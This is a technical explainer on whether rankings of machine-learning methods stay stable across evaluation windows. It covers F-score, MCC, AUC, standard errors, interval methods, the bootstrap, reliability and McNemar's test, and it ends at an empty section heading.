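# Are rankings of machine-learning methods stable across evaluation windows, and how can real differences be told from noise?

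## What is being compared, and what would a stable ranking be?

In machine learning, programs infer rules from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. A program might learn from past loan records which new borrowers are likely to default, or from old bug reports which source files probably contain a defect. Many methods can usually do this, and researchers choose among them by experiment. They train each method on some of the data, test it on data they held back, and rank the methods by score.

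Such a ranking is useful only if it holds on data that nobody has tested on yet. It often does, but the order can also change because the test data were few, because the world changed between one year's data and the next, or because the two methods were practically equal and a small disturbance was enough to put either one ahead. In all three cases, we see only that A beat B last year and lost to B this year. Telling the cases apart takes some vocabulary from machine learning and statistics.

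### Methods, models and the score on unlimited data

A method is a learning procedure that takes in training data and produces a trained model, which then labels new cases. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference between a method and a model with two products. A firm that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained model in the instrument, so it needs to know how good that model is. A firm that sells an email program that learns to filter junk mail ships the method itself, which produces a new filter for each customer. This firm needs to know which method usually produces good filters, and a test of a single filter is weak evidence about that.

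Research papers mostly make claims about methods rather than single trained models. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines an "oracle" score for each. A trained model's oracle score is the score it would get on unlimited data from the same source. A method's oracle score is an average over training sets of a given size, the random choices made during training, and test cases. Oracle scores can't be observed. For example, a model that labels 168 of 200 test cases correctly has an observed accuracy of 0.84, but its accuracy on unlimited data might be 0.81 or 0.87. The paper calls an observed ranking robust when it matches the ranking by oracle scores.

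NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2026 guidance on AI benchmarks, where it estimates "benchmark accuracy" separately from "generalized accuracy". According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions and the second is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

### F-score, MCC and AUC on one test set

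Take a test set of 200 cases, of which 40 belong to the positive class (the defaults, or the defective files). The share of positives is 20%. A confusion matrix counts how a model's predictions line up with the truth:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 24 true positives (TP) | 16 false negatives (FN) | 40 |
| Actually negative | 16 false positives (FP) | 144 true negatives (TN) | 160 |
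| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy, the share of cases the model labels correctly, is 168/200 = 0.84. That is only slightly better than the 0.80 a model would get by labeling every case negative.

Precision is the share of predicted positives that really are positive, 24/40 = 0.60. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, also 24/40 = 0.60 (the two agree only because there happen to be as many false positives as false negatives). The F-score is their harmonic mean:

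F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 48/80 = 0.60

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A model with precision 0.90 and recall 0.10 gets an F-score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.50.

True negatives appear nowhere in that formula. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells. It is the correlation between predicted and true classes, and runs from −1 through 0 (no better than chance) to +1:

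MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = (3,456 − 256) / 6,400 = 0.50

The F-score and MCC can differ greatly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, hold 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives fixed and raise the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. The F-score stays at 0.900, while MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899. The F-score also depends on which class is labelled "positive". Swapping the labels in the 200-case table raises it from 0.60 to 0.90, while MCC remains 0.50.

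Most classifiers output a number, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no. Moving the cut-off changes the confusion matrix, and therefore the F-score and MCC. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

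The 200 cases form 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one positive and one negative case, and the table shows the order of only some of them. The 24 true positives lie above the cut-off and the 144 true negatives below it, so those 24 × 144 = 3,456 pairs are in the right order. The 16 false negatives and 16 false positives form 256 pairs in the wrong order. In the other 2,688 pairs, both cases fall on the same side of the cut-off, so their order is unknown. The AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96. Calculating it requires the model's raw outputs. If those put 5,440 of the 6,400 pairs in the right order, the AUC is 0.85.

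Metrics penalise different mistakes, so two metrics can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a second model finds 32 of the 40 positives but also raises 32 false alarms. Its F-score is higher than the first model's (0.62 against 0.60), but its accuracy is lower (0.80 against 0.84). Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, treat such disagreement as an expected result of using metrics with different emphases. A ranking therefore depends on the metric, and comparing rankings between windows makes sense only if the metric stays the same.

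### Windows, splits and measures of spread

An evaluation window is the period the test data come from, such as January to June 2024. A split is one division of a dataset into training and test parts, for example 800 records to learn from and 200 to test on. Cross-validation repeats the splitting and averages the scores.

Suppose a method's F-scores over 16 windows have an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of windows will give a score within two standard deviations of the average, between 0.44 and 0.76. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. For independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which here is 0.08/√16 = 0.02.

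Readers often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is smaller. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many medical authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, and this formula assumes that the scores are independent. Scores from splits that reuse the same cases are not independent, so the formula underestimates the error.

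The average plus or minus two standard errors, 0.56 to 0.64, is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If people repeatedly calculate such intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of the intervals will contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). This does not imply that any one interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

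A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation is true. Usually one of those assumptions is that the two methods do not differ. If method A beats method B in 9 of 10 windows, the p-value is the probability that one method or the other would win at least 9 if each window were an independent, fair coin toss, which is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. This does not mean there is a 2% probability that the methods are equal. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value can also come from some other broken assumption. For example, the windows may not have been independent, or somebody may have picked those ten after looking at the results.

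### Three reasons a score changes

The simplest reason is that the test cases are different. If three of the positives that the model missed in the 200-case table had been slightly easier to spot, it would have had 27 true positives and 13 false negatives, and its F-score would have been 0.65 instead of 0.60. Sampling noise is variation that comes only from which cases happened to be in the test set. It changes the estimated score but not the model or its oracle score.

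Another reason is retraining, since running a method again on different training data or from a different random starting point produces a different model. Dietterich notes that for some methods, such as decision trees, adding or deleting a few training examples can change the model a great deal. Retraining can therefore change the model's oracle score, but not the method's, which is an average over all such models.

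Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of variation contributes. On five deep-learning tasks, they varied one source at a time over 200 runs and held the others fixed. Drawing a fresh random sample of the data, for both training and testing, caused the most variation in the score. A new random initialisation generally caused less than half as much variance. Error bars based only on rerunning a method from several random starts therefore tend to be too narrow, because they capture one of the smaller sources. In the classification tasks, the size of the test set alone accounted well for the variation due to data sampling.

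Both of these mechanisms can operate while the process behind the data stays the same. Dietterich's analysis assumes this, with every example drawn from one fixed probability distribution. Data collected over time often violate that assumption, and a change in the process is called drift. Drift can lower a model's scores even when the model recognises each class as well as before. If the model in the table still correctly identifies 60% of positives and 90% of negatives, but the share of positives falls from 20% to 10%, its expected counts per 200 cases become 12 true positives, 8 false negatives, 18 false positives and 162 true negatives. The F-score drops from 0.60 to 0.48 and MCC from 0.50 to 0.42. AUC does not change if the model's outputs within each class keep the same distribution.

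Once the data drift, the oracle score (the score on unlimited data of the same kind) is different for 2023 and 2024. A comparison of two real windows usually mixes all three reasons, because the later window has new cases, may come from a new process, and often involves a retrained model.

### Stable scores, stable rankings and better methods

People often confuse three claims: that a method's score is stable, that the ranking of methods is stable, and that one method is better than another. The invented F-scores below show the difference between the first two. They compare methods A and B on one problem, and C and D on another.

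| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Method B | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| A minus B | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Method C | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Method D | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| C minus D | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The scores of A and B vary widely across windows, but A leads by the same margin every time. Window 2 was harder for both. The scores of C and D vary little, but their order flips after the first window, which is a ranking reversal. The order depends on the paired difference, which is one method's score minus the other's on the same window, and the spread of the individual scores is a poor guide to that difference.

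In the literature, "stable" can refer to either scores or rankings. In *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) count a method's conclusions as stable if its score has a standard deviation below 0.05 across evaluations. C and D would meet this criterion, but A and B would not. They examine the rankings separately.

Both rows of the toy table have counterparts in practice. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that in image classification, a model's accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models largely does. He does not extend this claim to current benchmarks that combine many language tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

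The opposite pattern appears in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Rewording the prompts changed a typical model's overall score by 0.034, which is small compared with the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. But some models moved by up to seven places overall, and by up to ten on one text-similarity metric. The models in the middle had nearly the same scores, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model several places. The order in the middle was close to arbitrary, though the strong and weak groups stayed apart whatever the prompt.

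Comparing rankings of many methods requires a measure of partial agreement. The reversal rate is the share of pairs whose order differs from a reference order. Kendall's tau puts the same information on a scale from −1 to +1. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, tau = 1 − 2 × the reversal rate. The stability score in *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of language-model benchmarks, is the average tau between rankings from 100 random samples of a benchmark's questions. The study counts a score above 0.7 as high, although at 0.7 an average of 15% of pairs still change order from one sample to another.

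Saying that one method is better than another is a claim about their oracle scores, and observed rankings are only evidence for it. Dietterich counts two methods as different if their accuracy would differ on average, over training sets of a given size and over every case in the population. A stable ranking doesn't always establish such a difference. If each method produced one model, and the same two models are always scored on the same test cases, their order will never change, but the repeated results give no evidence of how the methods would compare after retraining. Rankings can also be unstable when the difference is real. If A's true advantage over B is 0.02 and sampling noise gives the paired difference a standard error of 0.04 in each window, A will finish behind B in about three windows out of ten.

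## How far can a score move by chance when the test set is small?

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation we would see if we scored the same trained model on many new test sets of the same size, drawn from the same source. We can estimate it from a single test set, but many researchers don't report it. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) searched a psychology database for articles that reported F-scores, or precision and recall, for large language models, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

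### Accuracy

Accuracy is the easiest case, because it is an average of ones (correct) and zeros (wrong). If a model's oracle accuracy is a, the variance of a single one-or-zero result is a(1 − a). The variance of an average of n independent results is n times smaller, so

standard error of accuracy = √(a(1 − a) / n)

Since a is unknown, we use the observed accuracy instead. For the model that labels 168 of 200 cases correctly, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.026. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The 95% interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it is 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or 0.79 to 0.89.

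The same formula works for recall, but n is now the number of actual positives, which is 40. The model found 24 of them, so recall is 0.60 and the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40) = 0.077, about three times as large as for accuracy. The interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75.

### The delta method for F-score and MCC

The F-score is not an average of ones and zeros, so the accuracy formula does not apply to it. The delta method gets around this by replacing the F-score's formula with a straight-line approximation.

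Write the four cells of the confusion matrix as shares of the test set: 0.12 true positives, 0.08 false positives, 0.08 false negatives and 0.72 true negatives. In a new test set these shares would be slightly different. If the differences are small, the F-score changes by about the change in each share times the slope of the F-score formula for that share, added up over the four cells. With D = 2TP + FP + FN (in shares, 0.40 here), the slopes are:

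- true positives: 2(1 − F)/D = +2.0
- false positives and false negatives: −F/D = −1.5
- true negatives: 0

Each test case is assigned the slope of its cell. The F-score of a new test set will differ from the oracle F-score by roughly the average of these values over the new cases, so we again need the variance of an average. The 200 values have a mean of zero and a variance of (24 × 2.0² + 32 × 1.5²)/200 = 0.84. The standard error of the F-score is therefore √(0.84/200) = 0.065, and the 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.73.

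Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, give a shorter form of the same result:

variance of F = F(1 − F)(2 − F)² / (2ν), where ν = TP + FP + FN

Here ν is 56, and the formula again gives 0.065. The approximation works well on large test sets. In *Statistical Formulas for F Measures*, Jiang (2020) simulated 10,000 test sets of 1,000 cases each, with half the cases positive, and used a version of the F-score that gives precision more weight. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.01283, and the formula's average estimate was 0.01280.

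The same steps work for MCC, but the slopes are more complicated. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) derives them. The first term of each cell's slope is the share in the diagonally opposite cell divided by the denominator of the MCC formula (0.16 in shares), with a minus sign if the cell holds errors. The slope is this term minus MCC times the average of 1/(the cell's row total) and 1/(its column total). For true positives this is 0.72/0.16 − 0.50 × 5 = +2.0. For false positives and false negatives it is −2.06, and for true negatives +0.125. The variance of the slopes across the 200 test cases is 1.17, so the standard error is √(1.17/200) = 0.077 and the interval is 0.35 to 0.65.

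True negatives count toward MCC, but the 144 of them contribute only about 1% of that variance. Nearly all of it comes from the 56 cases that are either positive or wrongly flagged as positive, as with the F-score. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (Tamura, Itaya and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more than two classes.

### AUC

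AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs that a model puts in the right order, and the 200-case test set has 6,400 such pairs. Suppose a model orders 5,120 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.80. Treating the pairs as 6,400 independent results would give a standard error of 0.005, which is about nine times too small. The pairs aren't independent because each positive case appears in 160 of them, so if one positive is unusually hard to spot, the model will get many of its pairs wrong.

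Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, account for this with two extra probabilities. Q1 is the probability that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. With A for the AUC, P positives and N negatives:

variance of AUC = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N)

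Estimating Q1 and Q2 directly requires the model's raw outputs, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the outputs' distribution makes little difference to the result. We can therefore assume that the outputs in each class follow an exponential distribution, which gives Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The formula then requires only the AUC and the two class sizes. For an AUC of 0.80, Q1 is 0.667 and Q2 is 0.711, so the variance is (0.16 + 1.04 + 11.31)/6,400 = 0.00195. The standard error is 0.044 and the interval is 0.71 to 0.89. The 6,400 pairs give about the same precision as 82 independent ones.

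This formula needs no data, so it is useful for planning a study. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* used it before analysing a blood marker in 193 patients with acute lung injury. Assuming an AUC of 0.75 and a split of 41 to 152 patients, the paper calculated a standard error of 0.047 and an interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which it judged narrow enough. That interval would be too wide to separate a marker with an AUC of 0.70 from one with 0.80.

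DeLong's 1988 estimator uses the raw outputs and assumes no particular distribution. For each positive case, it computes the share of negatives ranked below it, and for each negative case, the share of positives ranked above it. This gives a list of 40 numbers and a list of 160, each with a mean equal to the AUC. The estimated variance of the AUC is the variance of the first list divided by 40, plus the variance of the second divided by 160. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) gives the estimator alongside several alternatives. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the estimator leaves out a small term for individual pairs, which in the example is about 1% of the total.

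The two approaches usually give similar standard errors. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compares them on 40 tasks in which a program had to pick out molecules that bind to a protein. The standard errors were very close, although the data did not look much like the idealised distributions. The two tasks with the largest disagreement had the fewest positives, 8 and 16.

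### Why the number of positives matters most

| Metric | Score | Standard error, 200 cases | 95% interval | Standard error, 800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.013 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.032 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.077 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.038 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.044 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.022 |

The last column assumes the same scores and the same share of positives. The variances are all inversely proportional to the number of cases, so halving the standard error takes four times the data. Splitting the 200 cases into four windows of 50, each with 10 positives, doubles the standard error of the F-score in each window to 0.13. An F-score of 0.60 then has an interval of 0.35 to 0.85.

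Even with 200 cases per window, a fixed model's F-score can change a lot by chance. The difference between its scores on two separate windows has a standard error of √2 × 0.065 = 0.09, so the scores will differ by more than 0.09 about a third of the time.

These figures improve with more data only if the data are of the right kind. Adding 1,000 negatives to the test set, all of which the model correctly rejects, raises its accuracy to 0.97 and reduces the standard error of its accuracy from 0.026 to 0.005. The F-score and its standard error do not change, because they ignore true negatives.

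Lam and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to find suggestions in posts from a software forum. Only 87 of the 833 test posts contained suggestions. The model found 77 of them and raised 44 false alarms, for an F-score of 0.740 with a normal interval of 0.674 to 0.807. That interval is four times as wide as the one for accuracy on the same posts.

AUC behaves similarly. Raising the number of negatives from 160 to 1,600 lowers the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.042, and adding more would never bring it below 0.042. Raising the number of positives from 40 to 160, with 160 negatives, lowers it to 0.025. The number of positives matters more because DeLong's list for positives has only 40 entries and, under Hanley and McNeil's assumptions, produces about nine tenths of the variance.

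Jiang's planning rule is that the standard error of the F-score on a large test set is at most √(0.31/P), where P is the number of positives, whatever the model and the number of negatives. Guaranteeing a standard error of 0.025 therefore takes about 500 positives, which means 2,500 cases if 20% are positive and 25,000 if 2% are. The real error is often smaller than this worst case. With 40 positives, the bound is 0.088, compared with 0.065 in the example. Anglin's figures for recall are less pessimistic because they assume a particular performance. A 95% interval of ±0.05 takes roughly 140 positives if the true recall is 0.90 and 320 if it is 0.70.

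### Where the normal approximation fails

The intervals so far rely on two approximations, that the score follows a bell curve and that the observed score can stand in for the true one when estimating the noise. Both are less accurate when there are few cases or the score is close to 0 or 1.

The interval fails most clearly at a perfect score. A model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so its interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. For near-perfect scores, the interval can extend past 1. A less visible failure is that an interval of sensible width can still miss the true score too often. Statisticians measure this by coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value.

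Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often 95% normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contain a language model's true accuracy when the benchmark is small. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets for each at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the experiment five times. The intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often for smaller sets. They argue against using normal intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, but don't name a cut-off because the size at which the approximation becomes safe depends on the situation.

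Averaging coverage over all possible accuracies also hides how low it can fall. In Anglin's simulations with high true scores and fewer than 50 cases, normal intervals often had coverage below 90%, and at some sample sizes 60% or less.

Better intervals are not hard to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed score. This is similar to adding about four imaginary cases, half of them right and half wrong, which pulls the interval towards 0.5. For 20 correct out of 20, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. In their simulations, both had close to the right coverage at every test-set size.

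For the F-score, Lam and colleagues compared four methods: the normal interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval (an exact method that tends to be too wide) and two adaptations of Wilson's. They used six test-set sizes from 25 to 5,000 and three combinations of precision, recall and share of positives, with a million simulated test sets for each of the 18 conditions. When the true F-score was 0.80 and half the cases were positive, the results at 25 cases were:

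| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 0.343 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 0.382 |
| Wilson, applied directly to F | 94.9% | 0.368 |
| Wilson, applied to TP/ν and then converted | 95.2% | 0.328 |

In that condition, 23% of the normal intervals extended past 1. By 500 cases, the four methods were nearly indistinguishable. The last method is easy to use because F is a simple function of the proportion x = TP/ν, namely F = 2x/(1 + x). For the 200-case matrix, it gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.72, almost the same as the normal interval.

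A few hundred cases may not be enough when positives are rare. In all three combinations in this study, 50% or 80% of the cases were positive, so even the small test sets contained a fair number of positives. Chance variation in the F-score depends on ν, and 500 cases with 2% positives may have a ν of only about 15, roughly the same as the 25-case test sets in the table.

Itaya and colleagues did test rare positives, for MCC. They simulated a million test sets per condition, with 10% or 50% positives, and compared the plain delta-method interval with one that uses Fisher's z transformation, ½ ln((1 + MCC)/(1 − MCC)). The transformation stretches the scale near −1 and +1, where the distribution of MCC is most lopsided. The Fisher interval is symmetric on the stretched scale but becomes asymmetric when its ends are converted back to MCC. In the 200-case example, the interval changes from 0.35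 to 0.65 into 0.34 to 0.63. The table gives coverage for the plain interval first and the Fisher interval second.

| Share of positives | True MCC | 50 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 91% / 94% | 93% / 94% | 95% / 95% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 86% / 94% | 91% / 96% | 94% / 95% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 94% / 95% | 94% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 88% / 97% | 93% / 96% | 94% / 95% |

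The Fisher interval does better, but the 50-case column overstates its coverage. The simulation left out test sets for which an interval could not be calculated, such as those where the model made no errors. With 10% positives and a true MCC of 0.8, that removed 11% of the test sets. Readers who know Fisher's transformation from ordinary correlations may use the textbook variance, 1/(n − 3), but it assumes normally distributed data. In the same condition with 500 cases, it produced "95%" intervals with 57% coverage, and coverage did not improve with more data.

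No single minimum test-set size suits all these situations. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) examined several interval methods on 24 medical-imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric, how scores were averaged and the interval method.

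### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the algebra with computation, and works for almost any metric. For one trained model and one test set of n cases:

1. Draw n cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on this resampled test set. The model doesn't change, so each case keeps the prediction it already has.
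3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 1,000.
4. Sort the 1,000 scores. The 25th and the 975th are the ends of an approximate 95% interval.

This version, the percentile bootstrap, treats the test set as a stand-in for the population. It requires no derivatives or normal approximation, but the test set must resemble the population, and a small one may not. If a model gets 20 of 20 questions right, it also gets 20 of 20 in every resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the normal interval does. If the test set contains no cases that are difficult for the model, resampling cannot add them.

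Anglin tested percentile bootstrap intervals for the F-score when 10% of cases are positive. Coverage rarely reached even 90% with 30 to 100 cases, and it was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the method's coverage was too low for the F-score. Anglin's remedy is to add one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling, so that no cell is empty. Coverage was then almost always about 95%. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval for the F-score also starts by adding one to each cell, but then draws random sets of four population shares compatible with those counts and computes an F-score from each.

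A test set whose cases come in groups holds less information than its size suggests, and adding imaginary cases does not correct for this. Suppose a test set has 30 messages from each of several people, and the model is more accurate on some people's messages than on others'. Its answers for one person's messages then tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation within a group is ρ and each group has B cases, the variance is about 1 + ρ(B − 1) times what the simple formulas give. With ρ = 0.1 and B = 30 this is 3.9, so the true standard error is about twice the calculated one. The ordinary bootstrap also underestimates the error because it draws cases as if they were unrelated.

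The usual fix for grouped data is to resample people first, and then messages within each person. Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 messages each and found that this two-stage bootstrap, with imaginary cases added, had 94.7% coverage. Resampling whole people and keeping all their messages gave 91.7%. Both methods require knowing what the groups are. Records from the same customer or software project are obvious candidates, and cases from the same week may be related too.

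Resampling one window's cases can't show what the next window will contain if the data drift, or how retraining the model would change the score. An interval for one score also doesn't show which of two models is better, because that depends on their paired difference.

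## When is the gap between two methods large enough to trust?

Suppose that method A's F-score, averaged over all possible windows, is 0.02 higher than method B's, and that each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.08 from window to window. The scores vary by four times the gap, so we might expect the order to be close to random in any one window. Whether it is depends on how closely the two scores rise and fall together, because the variance of the paired difference is

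Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the correlation between the two scores multiplied by both standard deviations. If both scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the paired difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 0.08, that is 0.113 when the scores are uncorrelated and 0.016 when their correlation is 0.98.

### What can reorder two methods

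We can write a method's score in one window as a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + method effect + window effect + method-by-window interaction + noise

The method effect is how much better or worse a method is than the average method across all windows. The window effect is how much easier or harder a window is for every method. The interaction is an advantage or handicap that one method has in one window, for example because it works well when positives are rare and they were rare in that window. Noise is the remaining variation, which comes mostly from which cases were in the test set and from random choices during training.

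When we subtract B's score from A's in the same window, the overall average and the window effect cancel. This leaves the difference between the method effects, which is 0.02 in every window, plus the differences in interaction and noise, so only interaction and noise can put B ahead. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses the same cancellation to rank 1,348 language models on 5,761 shared questions, so the average difficulty of the questions has no effect on the order.

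The window effect cancels only if both methods are tested on the same windows. If A's score comes from 2023 and B's from 2024, their difference includes the difference between the years. Using the same windows also cancels some of the noise, because an unusually hard batch of test cases lowers both scores.

If the paired difference follows a bell curve with mean δ (the true gap) and standard deviation s, the chance that the worse method comes out ahead in one window is

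P(reversal) = Φ(−δ / s), where s = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a true gap of 0.02 and σ = 0.08, this gives:

| Correlation between the scores | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that B is ahead in one window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 29% |
| 0.98 | 0.016 | 11% |

All four rows would look identical in a report that gave only each method's mean and standard deviation. The chance falls below 5% only when the correlation reaches about 0.99.

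### More cases or more windows

More test cases per window reduce noise but not interaction. If interaction and noise each produce half the variance of the difference in the row with a correlation of 0.9, four times as many test cases per window would cut the noise variance to a quarter and lower the chance of a reversal from 29% to 24%. Unlimited test cases would lower it only to 21%, because B would really be the better method in about a fifth of the windows. We then need more windows to learn which method is better on average.

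Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, expresses this as a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance of method effects / (variance of method effects + error variance)

With W windows of n cases each, the error variance is the interaction variance divided by W, plus the per-case noise variance divided by W × n. Adding cases to each window reduces only the second term. If method effects and errors are both normally distributed, a reliability of 0.8 means that about 15% of method pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

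*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured these terms for AI agents, using 29,923 runs of 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The scaffold plays the same role here as the window does above, since it may suit some models better than others. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and on one benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

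*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares four language models by an AUC-type score under 36 versions of the prompt text around the test items. The interaction between model and prompt was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test item. A ranking from a single prompt had a reliability of 0.018, which implies that about 46% of model pairs are in the wrong order. Unlimited test items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54.

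### McNemar's test

Often there is only one test set and one trained model from each method. Suppose that two models classify the same 500 images:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 397 | 28 | 425 |
| A wrong | 23 | 52 | 75 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

A's accuracy on the 500 images is 0.85 and B's is 0.84. The gap comes entirely from the 51 images that only one model classifies correctly. A is right on 28 of them and B on 23, so the gap is (28 − 23)/500 = 0.01.

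The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for such tables in 1947. The test starts from the assumption that the two models would be equally accurate across the whole population of images. An image that only one of them gets right is then equally likely to favour either, like a fair coin toss. The number of images that only A gets right then has a mean of half the disagreements, and the test statistic is

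z = (28 − 23) / √(28 + 23) = 0.70

The two-sided p-value is 0.48, so a gap at least this large would arise about half the time between equally good models.

The standard error of the gap is √((51/500 − 0.01²)/500) = 0.014, which is larger than the gap itself (0.01). The 95% interval runs from −0.018 to 0.038. This calculation pairs the two methods' results on each image. If we treated the two accuracies as results from separate test sets, the standard error would be 0.023, and we would need about 1,300 images instead of 500 to get it down to 0.014.

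The formula for z uses a normal approximation. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests using it when both disagreement counts exceed about 25. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities, giving p = 0.58 in the example. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.49.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A 5% test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact test averaged only 2%, so it misses many real differences. The normal approximation exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the normal approximation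 at finding real differences. In one of their medical examples, with 6 disagreements in one direction and 16 in the other, the difference is significant at the 5% level with the normal approximation (p = 0.033) but not with the exact test (p = 0.053).

### The paired bootstrap

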